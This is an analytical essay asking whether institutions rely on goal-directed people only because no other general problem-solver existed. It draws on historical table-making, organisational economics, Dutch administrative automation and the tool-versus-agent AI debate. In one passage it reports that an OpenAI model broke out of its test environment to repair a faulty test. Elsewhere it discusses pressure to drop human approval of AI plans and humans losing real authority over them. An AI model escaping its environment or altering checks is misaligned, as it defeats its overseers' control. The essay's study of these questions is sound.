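# Whether institutions rely on goal-directed people only because no other general problem-solver existed

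## What institutions use people for, and why it matters for AI

Firms, courts and government offices solve problems that no single person could handle, and for most of history they did so by employing people, who pursue goals. Some people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) think hard problems may require goal-seekers, because every institution that copes with such problems is full of them. If so, a machine able to solve hard problems would also have to pursue goals. Others reply that institutions used people only because nothing else could do the work. The best evidence comes from cases in which an institution replaced its people with something else, or changed how much they could decide. An early case is the making of mathematical tables.

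### A factory for logarithms

In the 1790s the French state wanted new tables of logarithms and trigonometric functions to go with its new decimal units. It gave the job to Gaspard de Prony, an engineer who directed the national land survey. In *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, he told the French Academy of Sciences in 1824 that he could not have hoped to live long enough to finish by the older methods. After coming across Adam Smith's account of the division of labour in pin-making, he had decided to manufacture logarithms the same way.

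Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early calculating machines, described the workforce in an 1822 letter. Five or six eminent mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight experienced calculators turned them into starting numbers and checked the results. Sixty to eighty people, few of whom knew more than the first rules of arithmetic, did everything else by adding and subtracting in a prescribed order.

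The method of differences made this possible. Babbage demonstrated a machine of his own with the formula x² + x + 41, which gives 41, 43, 47, 53 and 61 for x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The gaps between neighbouring values are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the gaps between those gaps are always 2. Anyone who has the last value (61), the last gap (8) and the constant 2 can find the next value with two additions, without multiplying or knowing the formula: 8 + 2 = 10, then 61 + 10 = 71. The gaps in a logarithm table never become exactly constant, but with more layers of gaps, a formula of this kind comes close enough over a short stretch. De Prony's largest table used five layers.

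The planners wrote the top line of each hundred-line sheet, and the adders filled in the other ninety-nine, each doing 900 to 1,000 sums a day. The workshop did every calculation twice. De Prony estimated that at most 1 per cent of some 2.3 million numbers came from formulas and the rest from adding. He also noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors tended to come from the workers he thought least intelligent.

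The real workshop was less tidy. *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre* (Roegel, 2011) concludes from the payrolls that there were probably never more than 20 or 25 adders at a time. Writing down every step of a job is also harder than it looks, even when the job is addition. Roegel found that even these simple sums left a good deal unspecified, which de Prony probably realised too late.

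Babbage reckoned that his Difference Engine, a geared device for repeated addition, could cut a staff of ninety-six to twelve if the planners gave it their starting numbers. It would replace all the adders. One or two mathematicians would be enough, but only because the formulas were already in print. Planners would still be needed, but they would have somewhat less to do, since a machine hardly slows down on a longer run and they could space their starting values further apart. In *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* (1832), Babbage drew the commercial lesson that dividing labour lets an employer buy exactly the skill each process needs, and stop paying an accomplished mathematician to do the lowest arithmetic.

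### Which workers the machines replaced

Babbage's engine never went into regular use, and until the middle of the twentieth century the word "computer" usually meant a person. Daston (2017), in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, describes what happened when reliable calculating machines reached the British Nautical Almanac, an office that published astronomical tables for navigators. Before the machines, the superintendent could tell a man named Doaken to "Do the Moon Transit" and receive copy ready for the printer four or five months later. By the 1930s the office had split the same job among six or seven people, with 100 to 120 sets of instructions between them. Preparing the work now took 20 to 30 per cent of the total effort, but the new arrangement was still at least 20 per cent cheaper. Daston thinks historians have focused too much on de Prony's adders, whom Babbage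 wanted to mechanise, and too little on the planners, who broke a difficult formula into steps that anyone could follow. In her account, machines shifted the mental effort of calculation to other people rather than ending it.

In 1938, the Mathematical Tables Project in New York repeated de Prony's arrangement on a larger scale. It was a Depression work-relief scheme that employed about 450 people at its height. NIST's *Prehistory*, a history from the US standards institute, describes how a planning committee under the mathematician Gertrude Blanch designed the calculations and gave the workers worksheets. Most workers only added. Fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and one or two people divided. Because the workers did not understand negative numbers, they used black and red pencils and followed rules on a wall sign. Black plus black made black, red plus red made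 red, and if the colors were mixed, they were to hand the sheets to Group 2.

The scheme chose pencil and paper even though desk calculators were fairly common by then. *The Mathematical Tables Project*, a short history from the US National Security Agency, attributes this to the scheme's duty to employ as many people as possible. The results were still remarkably accurate, and David Alan Grier, a historian of computing, explains part of the reason in *Mathematics for the Unemployed*, an essay for the Mathematical Association of America. Blanch had learned that people who use the same method tend to make the same mistakes, so repeating a calculation was a poor check. Instead, she had her staff take the differences between successive numbers in a finished table, then the differences of those, until the results ought to have settled to a constant. A mistake showed up as a spike. During the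 Second World War she also removed units and physical descriptions from the worksheets, so that the staff could do the calculations without being able to guess which secret problem they were for. Some of the work was for the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

Electronic computers then took over the adding. SEAC, which NIST's *Standards Eastern Automatic Computer* describes as the first fully operational stored-program computer in the United States, began useful work in May 1950. By the 1960s, according to The Christian Science Monitor, machines did nearly all the number-crunching. The planners found new posts. NIST's *Beginnings* records that Blanch went to a new institute for numerical analysis in Los Angeles and that fifteen others from the project joined a government computation laboratory in Washington. In *The Best Of Times*, a programmer's memoir, Urban (2001) recalls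 that Ida Rhodes, who had sat on Blanch's committee, helped write the first programs for SEAC. Programming was much the same job as writing worksheets, but for a machine instead of a room full of people. Some human computers also moved into programming. Brynn Holland reports that the women who had calculated by hand at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory became its first programmers.

### Terms, with examples from the tables

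The adders did *rote work*, whose correct steps someone can write down in full beforehand (or nearly in full, given what Roegel found). De Prony faced an *open-ended problem*, whose solution steps nobody can list before work on it begins. He was instructed to produce the greatest monument to calculation ever conceived, but his instructions didn't mention dividing the labor as in Adam Smith's pin factory.

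An *optimizer* is anything that searches among possible actions or answers for those that score well on some objective. A route-finding program is an optimizer because it compares routes and returns the shortest. It is also a *non-agentic problem-solver*, meaning a system that answers the question put to it, however hard, without choosing further steps or pursuing an outcome in the world. The program returns its route and stops, whether or not anyone drives it. Babbage's engine was a very simple non-agentic problem-solver but not an optimizer, because it did not search among possible answers.

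A *goal-directed component* of a system chooses and revises its own steps to bring about an outcome. De Prony acted as one when a minister asked him to have a portable edition copied from the great tables. He foresaw that copyists would introduce errors, so he had his workshop compute the small tables afresh instead, which took nine days. An optimizer need not do this. A route-finding program searches extensively for a route but never revises its assigned task to suit the driver's purpose.

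Institutions direct their people with different kinds of rules. An *if-then rule* fixes what to do when stated conditions hold, like the sign about the coloured pencils. A *goal rule* sets an aim and leaves the means open; "Do the Moon Transit" is an almost pure example. *Discretion* is the freedom to decide a case on its merits where the rules do not settle it. Doaken had a great deal of discretion over how to do his calculation, while the adders in New York had almost none and passed on any sum that fell outside their rules.

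A *workflow* is a sequence of steps that a designer fixes in advance, with people or models carrying out single steps. The Nautical Almanac's hundred-odd sets of instructions made up a workflow. In a workflow built on language models (programs that have learned from a vast amount of text to produce more of it), the models would fill in the boxes on the Almanac's instruction sheets. An *AI agent* is a language model run in a loop, where it chooses each action based on the results of the last. It would get the same instruction as Doaken and the same freedom in carrying it out.

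### What an employer gets with a person

An employer who hires someone like Doaken gets four things, which come together so reliably that one can forget they are separate. The first is general competence, the ability to deal with problems that nobody trained the person for. The second is the pursuit of an assigned goal. The third is persistence over a long time, which in Doaken's case meant months without further instruction. The fourth is the person's own aims, which the employer did not assign and may not know about.

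Employers pay for competence, persistence and pursuit of the assigned goal. They mostly try to contain workers' private aims, using supervisors, audits, contracts and background checks, all of which cost money. The history of computing has many examples of human workers with such aims, which adding machines lack. Many of de Prony's adders had come to his workshop to sit out the Revolution in safety. Daston relates that in 1837 British human computers rebelled against working an extra hour a day to finish the calculations for Halley's Comet. A century later, Grier recounts, the US government investigated Blanch for suspected communist sympathies before dismissing the charges.

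This accounting is a bit too simple, though, because wages only work on someone who wants something. In 1795 one of de Prony's adders, Louis Saget, wrote to ask for a raise, saying he was among the best and computed 200 logarithms a day. Roegel found that Saget earned 2,600 francs while the others earned 3,400, and that de Prony settled on 3,000. Saget's wish for money was a nuisance to his employer, but it was presumably also why he came to work. An institution usually gets people to pursue its goals by appealing to their private aims, so it can restrain those aims but could hardly do without them.

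Machines need not have the same combination of properties. Babbage expected a falling weight to keep his engine running at a steady rate for any length of time, so it would have had persistence and very little else. A machine might have broad competence and no goals, or it might persistently pursue an assigned goal while having no aims of its own. Worry about advanced AI centres on systems that acquire aims nobody gave them, but a system can also do harm by pursuing an assigned goal too literally or by means its owner would have forbidden. So it matters a good deal which of these properties difficult work requires.

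### Two explanations

According to the *availability explanation*, institutions used goal-directed people because no other general problem-solver existed. An office that needed judgement, or even just a way to work out what the writer of a muddled letter wanted, had to hire a person, and people have goals. If this explanation is right, the presence of goal-directed people in every ministry and firm is no evidence that the work requires them, just as horse-drawn carriages in the eighteenth century were no evidence that transport requires an animal.

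The *necessity explanation* is that open-ended problems require goal-directed components, whether human or machine. If nobody can list the steps beforehand, something has to choose them along the way, notice when they fail, and choose again, guided by the intended outcome. On this view, an institution that replaced all its people with machines would still need some of those machines to be goal-directed.

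Institutions may rely on goal-directed people both because no other general problem-solver existed and because the work requires goals. These explanations differ on what happens once a competent substitute without goals exists. If availability is the whole explanation, the substitute should do the work about as well as people do. If the work requires goals, its quality should fall, or goal-seeking should appear elsewhere in the system, perhaps in a supervisor who now does more than before.

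If hard problems can be solved without goal-directed parts, AI developers could build very capable systems that only answer questions and leave people to pursue the outcomes. If they can't, a system that solves such problems from start to finish is likely to be goal-directed itself, whatever its builders intended. Limiting an AI to giving advice would not fully avoid this problem, because its plans may call for goal-directed parts. Asked how to shorten a hospital's waiting list, a system with no goals of its own might reasonably recommend appointing a manager with a budget and the authority to change things, or putting an AI agent in charge if machines can do the manager's job.

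### Three questions to ask of every case

If someone could have written the steps down beforehand, the work was rote. Doing it without goal-seekers tells us little, because neither side thinks rote work needs them. But most jobs mix rote work with other kinds. Nine of an office's files in ten may follow the rules, and much then depends on what happens to the tenth.

A fixed program, a language model in a workflow and an AI agent are very different substitutes for people. An AI agent that replaces a clerk is also goal-directed, so its success cannot show that the job could be done without a goal-directed component. The reason for employing people also matters. The Mathematical Tables Project kept hundreds of people on work that machines could already do, because the scheme's purpose was to provide jobs.

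*Who or what still pursued the goal afterwards?* This question is the easiest to get wrong, because the answer depends on whether one looks at the organisation from outside or inside. Boer and Sileno (2018), in *Institutional Metaphors for Designing Large-Scale Distributed AI*, point out that an organisation can appear from outside as a single actor with goals, and from inside as an arrangement of roles. An office may keep pursuing its aims even if none of its machines pursues any, so long as a director, a programmer or an appeals board keeps checking the results against the purpose and changes the procedure when the results no longer serve it.

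Both explanations predict what happened with the tables. Planners could write down nearly all of the adders' steps, and machines without goals took over the adding. The planners still pursued the goal and went on to write programs.

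## The two explanations and the arguments for each

The arguments for the two explanations come from the history of table-making, from economics and the study of organisations, and from a dispute about AI safety that began in 2012.

### Why the presence of people proves so little

The availability explanation has four steps:

1. Until recently, only human beings could deal with problems that nobody had prepared them for.
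2. Human beings have goals, and an employer cannot hire the competence without them.
3. So institutions would have been full of goal-directed people whether or not the work required goals.
4. Something that anyone would expect to see either way is weak evidence for either view.

David Klahr and Harold Leavitt came close to this argument in the 1960s, in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*. They described how a large manufacturer would handle its payroll before computers. It would break the job into steps, assign them to clerks and set supervisors over the clerks, because people are "reasonably flexible tools" who can do both the sums and the supervising. Klahr and Leavitt thought that if computer programs had existed when the payroll problem first arose, firms might well have used one from the start, provided it cost no more. People on either side can accept this, since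 payroll is rote work. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about the design of AI systems, made the broader claim in 2023. He wrote in *Role Architectures* that every large-scale effort has put people into its roles, and that "the world's intelligent systems have been human beings".

It is hard to dispute that people were the only general problem-solvers. Markets and rulebooks also solve problems, but people have to trade in the markets and write the rules. Evidence for the second step comes from how employers manage people. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) summarises the work of Simon, an economist and political scientist who studied how organisations reach decisions. He listed five ways executives get employees to carry out a plan: dividing up the tasks, setting standard practices, passing decisions downwards, keeping channels of communication open, and training and indoctrination.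 Any workforce, even a mechanical one, would need some of these, but indoctrination is for workers with views of their own. The need for it does not settle whether the work requires goals.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, shows how weak the evidence from institutions is. Let N be the claim that open-ended work needs goal-directed components, and let E be the observation that the institutions doing such work are full of goal-directed people. Then:

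P(N given E) = P(E given N) × P(N) ÷ [P(E given N) × P(N) + P(E given not-N) × P(not-N)]

Suppose someone starts with P(N), the probability that the work needed goals, at 50 per cent. If the work did need goals, institutions would almost certainly have employed goal-directed people, say with 99 per cent probability. If it did not, they would very probably have employed them anyway, say with 95 per cent probability, because there was nobody else to hire. Learning that institutions employed goal-directed people throughout their history then raises P(N) by only one percentage point, to 0.495 ÷ (0.495 + 0.475), or about 51 per cent.

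The percentages are invented, but only their ratio matters, and it is close to 1 for anyone who accepts that there was nobody else to hire. Someone who began by thinking it 20 per cent likely that goals are needed would end just below 21 per cent. If goal-free problem-solvers had been available for centuries and institutions had still hired people, E might be only 30 per cent likely without a need for goals, and a starting probability of 50 per cent would rise to 77.

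Counting more institutions doesn't help either, because they all hired from the only species available and so aren't independent tests. If they were independent, each one would multiply the odds by 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04, and a hundred of them would raise a probability of 50 per cent to 98 per cent.

The availability explanation removes one piece of evidence that the work needs goals, but it gives no evidence that the work doesn't need them, since 51 is no lower than 50. Someone who believes for other reasons that the work needs goals can go on believing it.

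In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed that language models might supply general competence without goals. A champion weightlifter can walk 24 metres with a 300-kilogram load. Barak can't, but with a forklift he can beat her, so it makes sense to treat strength as a property of the person and machine together. GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, might do the same for intelligence. Developers used most of the computing for these models on one task, continuing a piece of text, and people can phrase almost any question as a text to continue. A model that gets better at this task therefore gets better at answering questions in general. Barak called it a "generic problem-solver" and saw no reason why it should become an agent as it improved.

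Barak acknowledges that a model, like a forklift, needs a driver who uses its intelligence to pursue a goal. That driver may be a person or an AI agent built from the same model. His argument makes it plausible that competence can exist without goals, but it doesn't establish how much direction an open-ended job needs or whether a person could provide all of it.

### When the instructions run out

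Someone who accepts the necessity explanation can agree with all of this, because the better arguments for it are about how open-ended work proceeds, regardless of who does it.

One argument is that instructions never cover everything. In *Organizations*, James March and Herbert Simon treated "performance programs", an organisation's ready-made routines, separately from planning and innovation, where there is no routine to follow. Klahr and Leavitt ranked three jobs by how routine they are. Preparing a payroll is routine. Scheduling a factory's production is less so, and the people who do it have looser roles and more committees. Deciding whether to build more factories is so ill-defined that the group handling it has hardly any structure, and its members often find it harder to identify the problem than to solve it. Problems tend to enter a firm at the top in this vague state. Executives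 identify the problem, make it more definite and pass it down, and each level below makes it more routine.

This is roughly what de Prony did with his logarithms. If his case is typical, open-ended work higher up in an organisation creates the rote work at the bottom, and a machine that takes over the rote work leaves the open-ended work untouched. Klahr and Leavitt, however, thought that "heuristic" programs, which narrow a search by making good but fallible guesses, would reach upper management within some years. They could not point to any such programs in industry.

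Economists describe the same gap in terms of contracts. A contract is *incomplete* when the parties cannot describe in advance what they will want done, and they can then agree on little more than who will decide. Simon described employment contracts this way in 1951: the worker lets the boss choose the worker's tasks, within an agreed range.

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) built a mathematical model in which a boss hires a subordinate to look for a project. At the start neither knows which projects are any good, and each can put effort into finding out. The boss has *formal authority*, the right to decide. But if she has learned nothing, she will approve whatever the subordinate recommends, because choosing one herself without information could be worse. The subordinate then has *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A boss who is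 overloaded or has an urgent deadline will often be in this position.

Some made-up numbers show the trade-off. The best project is worth 100 to the boss. The subordinate's favourite is worth only 60 to her on average, because he also cares about his career and about how much work the project will be. Let E be the chance that she finds out which project is which, and e the chance that he does. If she keeps the decision, she can expect

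E × 100 + (1 − E) × e × 60.

With E at 30 per cent and e at 50 per cent, that is 30 + 21 = 51. If she hands the decision over for good, she can expect

e × 60 + (1 − e) × E × 100.

Now that she can't overrule him, he has more reason to look hard and she has less. If e rises to 80 per cent and E falls to 20, the sum is 48 + 4 = 52, and delegating leaves her slightly better off. If e rises only to 60 per cent, the sum is 44, and she should have kept the decision. Aghion and Tirole call this a trade-off between initiative and loss of control.

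The model only partly supports the necessity explanation. The instructions would have a gap whether a person or a machine did the work. But in the model's equations, the subordinate would make no effort to learn anything if he stood to gain nothing for himself. A machine needs no such incentive, since it searches when somebody runs it. If a machine could search as well as the delegated subordinate (e = 80 per cent) and had no favourites of its own, the boss could keep the decision and expect 30 + 0.7 × 80 = 86. On the availability explanation, institutions lost the difference between 52 and 86 because they had only people to hire.

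The figure of 86 depends on the machine knowing what the boss wants, which is a strong assumption given that she could not write it down. Whenever the instructions run out, something has to understand their purpose, but it does not have to pursue that purpose itself. A good tax adviser can understand that a client wants to retire at sixty and answer the client's question without taking on retirement at sixty as a goal. If the instructions have few gaps and the client comes back at each one, a non-agentic problem-solver may be enough.

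### When the next step depends on the last result

Suppose an engineer is looking for a single break in a cable of 1,024 segments, and can test at any joint whether a signal gets that far. If she tests the middle joint, then the middle joint of the half that contains the break, and so on, she finds it in ten tests. If she had to choose all the joints before seeing any results, she would need to test all 1,023, because if she skipped one and the break was next to it, she couldn't tell which of the two neighbouring segments was broken.

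The pseudonymous essayist Gwern relies heavily on savings like these in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Researchers who review a trial's results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the cases that a fixed design would require. A learning program that picks its own examples can also need far fewer of them. On one toy problem, the number needed to reduce the error rate to ε grows in proportion to log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε for a program that takes examples as they come. *45 Thoughts About Agents*, a recent commentary, makes the more general claim that any intelligence, artificial or biological, can do more if it explores a problem and adjusts as it goes. It also claims that serious AI was always obviously going to require agents, which is a much stronger claim.

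The need to adapt is an argument for goal-directed components only when nobody could have foreseen what they would have to adapt to. The engineer testing the cable follows an if-then rule. If the signal arrives, she tests further along, and if it doesn't, she tests nearer. Her steps depend on the results, but they were all written down beforehand, so a machine with no goals could follow them. If she gets a result the rule doesn't cover, such as a cable with no break and a customer who still can't get a signal, she has to decide what she is really trying to achieve and what to check next.

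Even then, the choosing and the answering might be separable. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. The relevant part circulates as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. In his account, an agent and a tool both first calculate which action would score best given the available data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool shows the result to a person, as Google Maps shows a route. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out. If the program would do better with more data, it can report what to collect and why, and a person can collect it.

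In the engineer's case, the program would suggest a test, and she would carry it out, type in the result and ask again. Together they would form a goal-directed system, but only she would be pursuing a goal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, answered later that year in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He thought Karnofsky had made the calculation sound too simple. People took fifteen years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to find an algorithm that could solve every position in 20. Researchers studied the structure of the puzzle, wrote new programs, ran them and tried again, rather than scoring a list of options. He argued that a machine would have to do this kind of research itself to find better plans than people can.

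If Yudkowsky is right, removing the execution step still leaves the machine choosing and revising steps before any person sees a plan. Research that ends in an answer is probably safer than action in the world, but a system that spends a month choosing its own experiments to settle a question is hard to describe as free of goals, since settling the question is its goal. The distinction between a non-agentic problem-solver and a goal-directed component is clear for a route-finder but becomes less clear as the questions get harder.

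Yudkowsky also doubted that a person could check the results. If the machine recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, the person who asked may be unable to confirm even how the protein will fold. She is then like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed boss, because she has formal authority over the plan while the machine has the real authority.

### What it costs to keep asking a person

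In 2012, Karnofsky thought that nearly all software could run as a tool. Yudkowsky pointed out that most of it doesn't. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's permission, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and a factory robot moves by itself instead of displaying movements for a worker to make. People overlook most such programs because they mainly notice the ones that need their input. Most software runs without that input because a person's advice usually isn't worth the trouble of getting it.

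Gwern puts numbers on the cost with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction h of the total time goes to a step that nobody can speed up, then no improvement to the rest can make the whole more than 1/h times faster. A human supervisor who takes up half the time needed for each trade limits a trading program to twice its present speed, however good the program gets. (Gwern also has it that eliminating a step that takes 10 per cent of the time raises output by no more than 10 per cent. The correct figure is 11, since the same work now fits into nine-tenths of the time.)

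The pressure to skip human approval grows as the machines improve. Suppose a system takes nine hours to draw up a plan and a person takes one hour to approve it. Skipping the approval would save a tenth of the time, which is hardly worth the risk. If a new system plans a hundred times faster, the planning takes under six minutes and the whole job takes about 65, of which approval is 92 per cent. Skipping the approval would then make the job about twelve times faster.

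People can also become the weakest part of the process. Gwern describes this happening in "advanced chess", in which people and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program proposed moves and the people picked among them. By about 2007, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people eventually did little more than prepare openings.

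This explains why people drop out of fast processes, but not what replaces them. A trading program can follow fixed rules very fast, and a chess program that no longer waits for its partner still only chooses moves. Amdahl's law also has little force where a process is slow for other reasons. An hour's wait for approval makes little difference to a three-year drug trial. The law supports the necessity explanation where a job is both fast and open-ended, so decisions nobody could have specified in advance arise faster than people can make them.

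### Can an agent always match a tool?

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always decline to act and just give an answer, which makes it a tool, so it can match a tool when acting doesn't help and do better when it does. In mathematical terms, the best option in a set is at least as good as the best option in any of its subsets.

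This is correct for the best possible agent. The agents that people build have to learn when not to act, and Gwern says this requires enough data for the agent to learn to stop acting where actions don't help. Where actions do help, the agent must look far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. The proof fails without these conditions. For example, a program might be able to answer a medical question at once or order tests first. If it has seen too few cases to learn which tests are pointless, it will order some of them and do worse than a program that could only answer.

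The proof needs two more conditions that Gwern doesn't list. One is that the freedom to act has no downside. In practice, somebody has to guard against bad actions and deal with the damage from those that get through. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose losses mounted too quickly for people to step in.

The other is that agent and tool should have had equal resources for learning, and Barak's forklift is relevant here again. Learning by prediction is quick because the text already exists and the model can practise on it without waiting for anything to happen. Learning by action means acting and then seeing what follows. If that is the slower way to acquire general competence, it makes sense to build a very large predictor first, then add a little training to turn it into an agent where someone needs one. Barak was describing the models of 2023. His division of labour doesn't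 conflict with Gwern's proof, since an agent built on the predictor can do whatever the predictor does, but it does weaken the idea that the intelligence comes from the agency. Gwern partly agrees, calling learning by trial and reward a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

Even if the proof holds, it shows only that agents are never worse than tools, which is compatible with the two doing equally well on every problem. Gwern allows that a reader might accept the proof and still think tools just as intelligent. The argument therefore depends heavily on Gwern's further claim that acting helps almost everywhere. Much of the support for this claim comes from choices made within neural networks. Networks do better when they can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing and which examples to learn from, and Gwern counts all of these choices as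 actions. But a network that concentrates on the third word of a sentence is not trying to bring anything about in the world. Such examples show that optimizers are useful, which both sides already accept.

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a better example. It first learned to predict the moves of human players, which made it about as good as a professional. Then it played against itself and became better than any human. It had to act to learn, but once trained, it only had to output where to put the next stone.

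In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong reached a similar conclusion to Gwern's with a shorter argument. If you ask a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal within your means, those means include the tool itself, which may be the cleverest thing you own. Armstrong concluded that for almost any goal, the best plan will be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues it. One commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would stop. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" doesn't limit what the plan can include. He is right, but as evidence for necessity his argument is circular, because turning the tool into an agent is the best plan only if an agent would do the job better than people advised by a tool, which is the point in dispute.

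Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at the same institute, returned to the subject in 2025 on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their page *Aren't AIs just tools?* links agency to the length of the task, because an AI must take more initiative by itself on a longer job. They expect training for effectiveness to make AIs more driven, whatever their makers intend, and they cite an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. They also point out that AI companies are building agents on purpose, because customers want them and investors are excited about them. If companies would build agents whether or not the work required them, a world full of AI agents is weak evidence that it does, for much the same reason that a world full of clerks was. It is somewhat better evidence than the clerks were, because customers now have an alternative.

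### Splitting the work as institutions do

Institutions seldom let one person propose a project, judge it, carry it out and audit the result. In 2023 Drexler suggested dividing these roles among AI systems too, in what he called an open agency. Some models propose plans, and others criticise and compare them. Most proposals are discarded. In *Role Architectures* he leaves the choice between plans to people. Agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a schedule and a budget, and other systems monitor the results so that someone can revise the plan. He had in mind large projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, and thought a single agent might work well for playing a board game or driving a car.

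This deals with several of the arguments for necessity. The instructions don't have to cover everything, because when they run out, someone can ask for a new plan. Later steps can depend on earlier results. One model can fill several roles with little more than a change of prompt, so the extra checks require computing time instead of more paid staff.

An open agency still has goal-directed components. Drexler describes the parts that act as "diverse task-oriented agents", and he needs them, since somebody has to get the factory's permits and deal with the supplier who delivers the wrong steel. These agents have goals, just as a builder does who wants the roof on by Friday. Drexler claims that no single component has to combine holding the overall goal, making the plans and having the power to carry them out. That may matter a great deal for safety. He does not claim that open-ended work can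 be done without goals, and a successful open agency would be compatible with either explanation.

In 2022, Soares objected to an earlier version of the idea, in which separate AI services each handle part of a problem. Soares argued that either the services lack what is central to intelligence and can't do much, or one of them has enough general intelligence to bring back the whole problem of making a powerful AI do what its makers intend.

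Drexler allows the parts of an open agency to be extremely capable. The open agency, he writes, describes roles, and "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so an extremely capable model could fill any of them. Soares agrees that a part might be very capable, but the two disagree about whether such a part would have goals that reach beyond its assignment. This is the original question applied to the planning department instead of the whole firm. Drexler thought language models had already refuted the idea that intelligence entails goals, since they learn to predict text without caring what the text is about. He also warned that they readily play characters who do have goals, including the power-hungry machines of science fiction, and that further training on human feedback could give them preferences of their own. Soares offered no experimental evidence, and in 2022 hardly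 any existed.

### What each explanation predicts

Language models make it possible to state the two predictions more exactly. If availability is the whole explanation, it should make little difference whether anyone can write down the steps of a job. As the underlying models improve, a workflow should catch up with an agent built on the same model, including on open-ended problems. Where institutions still prefer agents, the reasons should be speed, price or convenience.

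If open-ended work needs goal-directed components, a better model will not close the gap by itself. Workflows should do well on the cases their designers foresaw and fail on the others. Designers might then let the model retry, choose its own tools and decide when it has finished, until the workflow had become an agent. Otherwise they would leave the workflow alone, and people would handle the failures.

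The cleanest test keeps the model the same and changes only whether it may choose its own steps, so that a difference in results can't come from a difference in competence. Such a test can change the probability that goals are necessary much more than the old evidence from institutions could. Suppose someone starts at 50 per cent. They might think a workflow has a 60 per cent chance of equalling an agent on truly open-ended problems if goals are unnecessary, and a 10 per cent chance if goals are necessary. If the workflow did equal the agent, their probability of necessity would fall to 14 per cent. A clear win for the agent would be weaker evidence, because agents can also win for reasons of convenience. If such a win had a 90 per cent chance when goals are necessary and a 40 per cent chance otherwise, it would raise their probability from 50 to 69 per cent.

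But if the workflow kept up only because an engineer repaired it after every surprise, its success was about equally likely under both explanations, so it shouldn't change the odds.

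## Dutch student grants and traffic fines decided by computer

When machines took over the making of tables, they produced the same numbers that people had. It is harder to tell whether a computer that takes over a government office's decisions about people is doing the old job or a different one. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces two Dutch examples, student grants and traffic fines, from when officials judged every case to when computers decided nearly all of them.

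### Student grants

Early in the twentieth century the Dutch state began giving scholarships to gifted young people without money. Officials decided whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough, and how much to pay. They had a great deal of discretion because the education ministry regarded a grant as more a favour than a right. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They knew most of their students and sometimes phoned them to ask how they were doing. They gave girls less than boys, on the grounds that girls could sew their own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

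Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first only to store information and print the officers' decisions. By the early 1980s the computer proposed the decision, and the officers did little more than accept or reject it. Then the Student Finance Act of 1986 specified the assessment in such detail that the officers had nothing left to judge. Form processors replaced them and typed in what students had written, and the computer made the decision and printed the letter. A person assessed an application only if the student lodged a formal objection.

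Students complained a lot about the new system, and the staff disliked what had become conveyor-belt work. The agency reorganised again in about 1996. Students began entering their own data, and the form processors started to disappear too.

### Traffic fines

Until 1990, the Netherlands handled speeding under criminal law. A police officer who stopped a driver might give only a warning, depending on the impression the driver made. Otherwise the officer wrote a ticket, which was legally an offer not to prosecute if the driver paid. If the driver didn't pay, a prosecutor reconsidered the case and could drop it, lower the amount or make a second offer, usually a higher one. After that, the case could go to a judge. At each stage somebody could ask why the driver had been speeding and whether it had put anyone in danger.

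The old system took a great deal of work. The police recorded about 2.5 million traffic offences in 1985, and 300,000 of them reached a judge, according to *Evaluatie Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften* (de Wilde and Nauta, 2025), the first full evaluation of the law that replaced that system. In 82 per cent of the criminal cases heard, neither the accused nor a lawyer turned up. If drivers ignored their letters, their cases went to a judge even though they hadn't asked for a hearing.

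The 1990 law moved minor offences out of criminal law. A camera photographs the number plate, the police send the data to CJIB, a central collection agency, and its computers produce the fine. An enforcement officer still formally imposes it, but the system fills in the amount from a fixed list. Driving 15 kilometres an hour too fast costs the same whatever the reason. If nobody has identified the driver, the fine goes to the car's registered keeper, so the office no longer has to find out who was driving.

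A driver who ignores the letters about a traffic fine now owes more. The fine rises by 50 per cent after the first reminder and that amount doubles after the second, so €100 becomes €300. No judge sees the case unless the driver appeals. The Netherlands issued nearly 8 million of these fines in 2024. Fewer than 1 per cent of fines lead to a court case, compared with 12 per cent of offences in 1985.

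### How one automated step led to the next

Bovens and Zouridis explain the change by arguing that automating one step makes an office standardise the step before it, because a computer can take over a step only if its input has a fixed form. Suppose the office wants to save typing by having the computer print its decision letters. It needs standard letters, which require a limited set of possible decisions. It can then write a standard method for sorting applicants into those decisions. The method shows exactly which facts matter, so the office can put those facts on a form, which then determines what an official may ask a student.

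The acts of 1986 and 1990 also adapted the law to the computers by removing the judgements that the computers could not make. According to Bovens and Zouridis, there was never an explicit debate about whether this was desirable.

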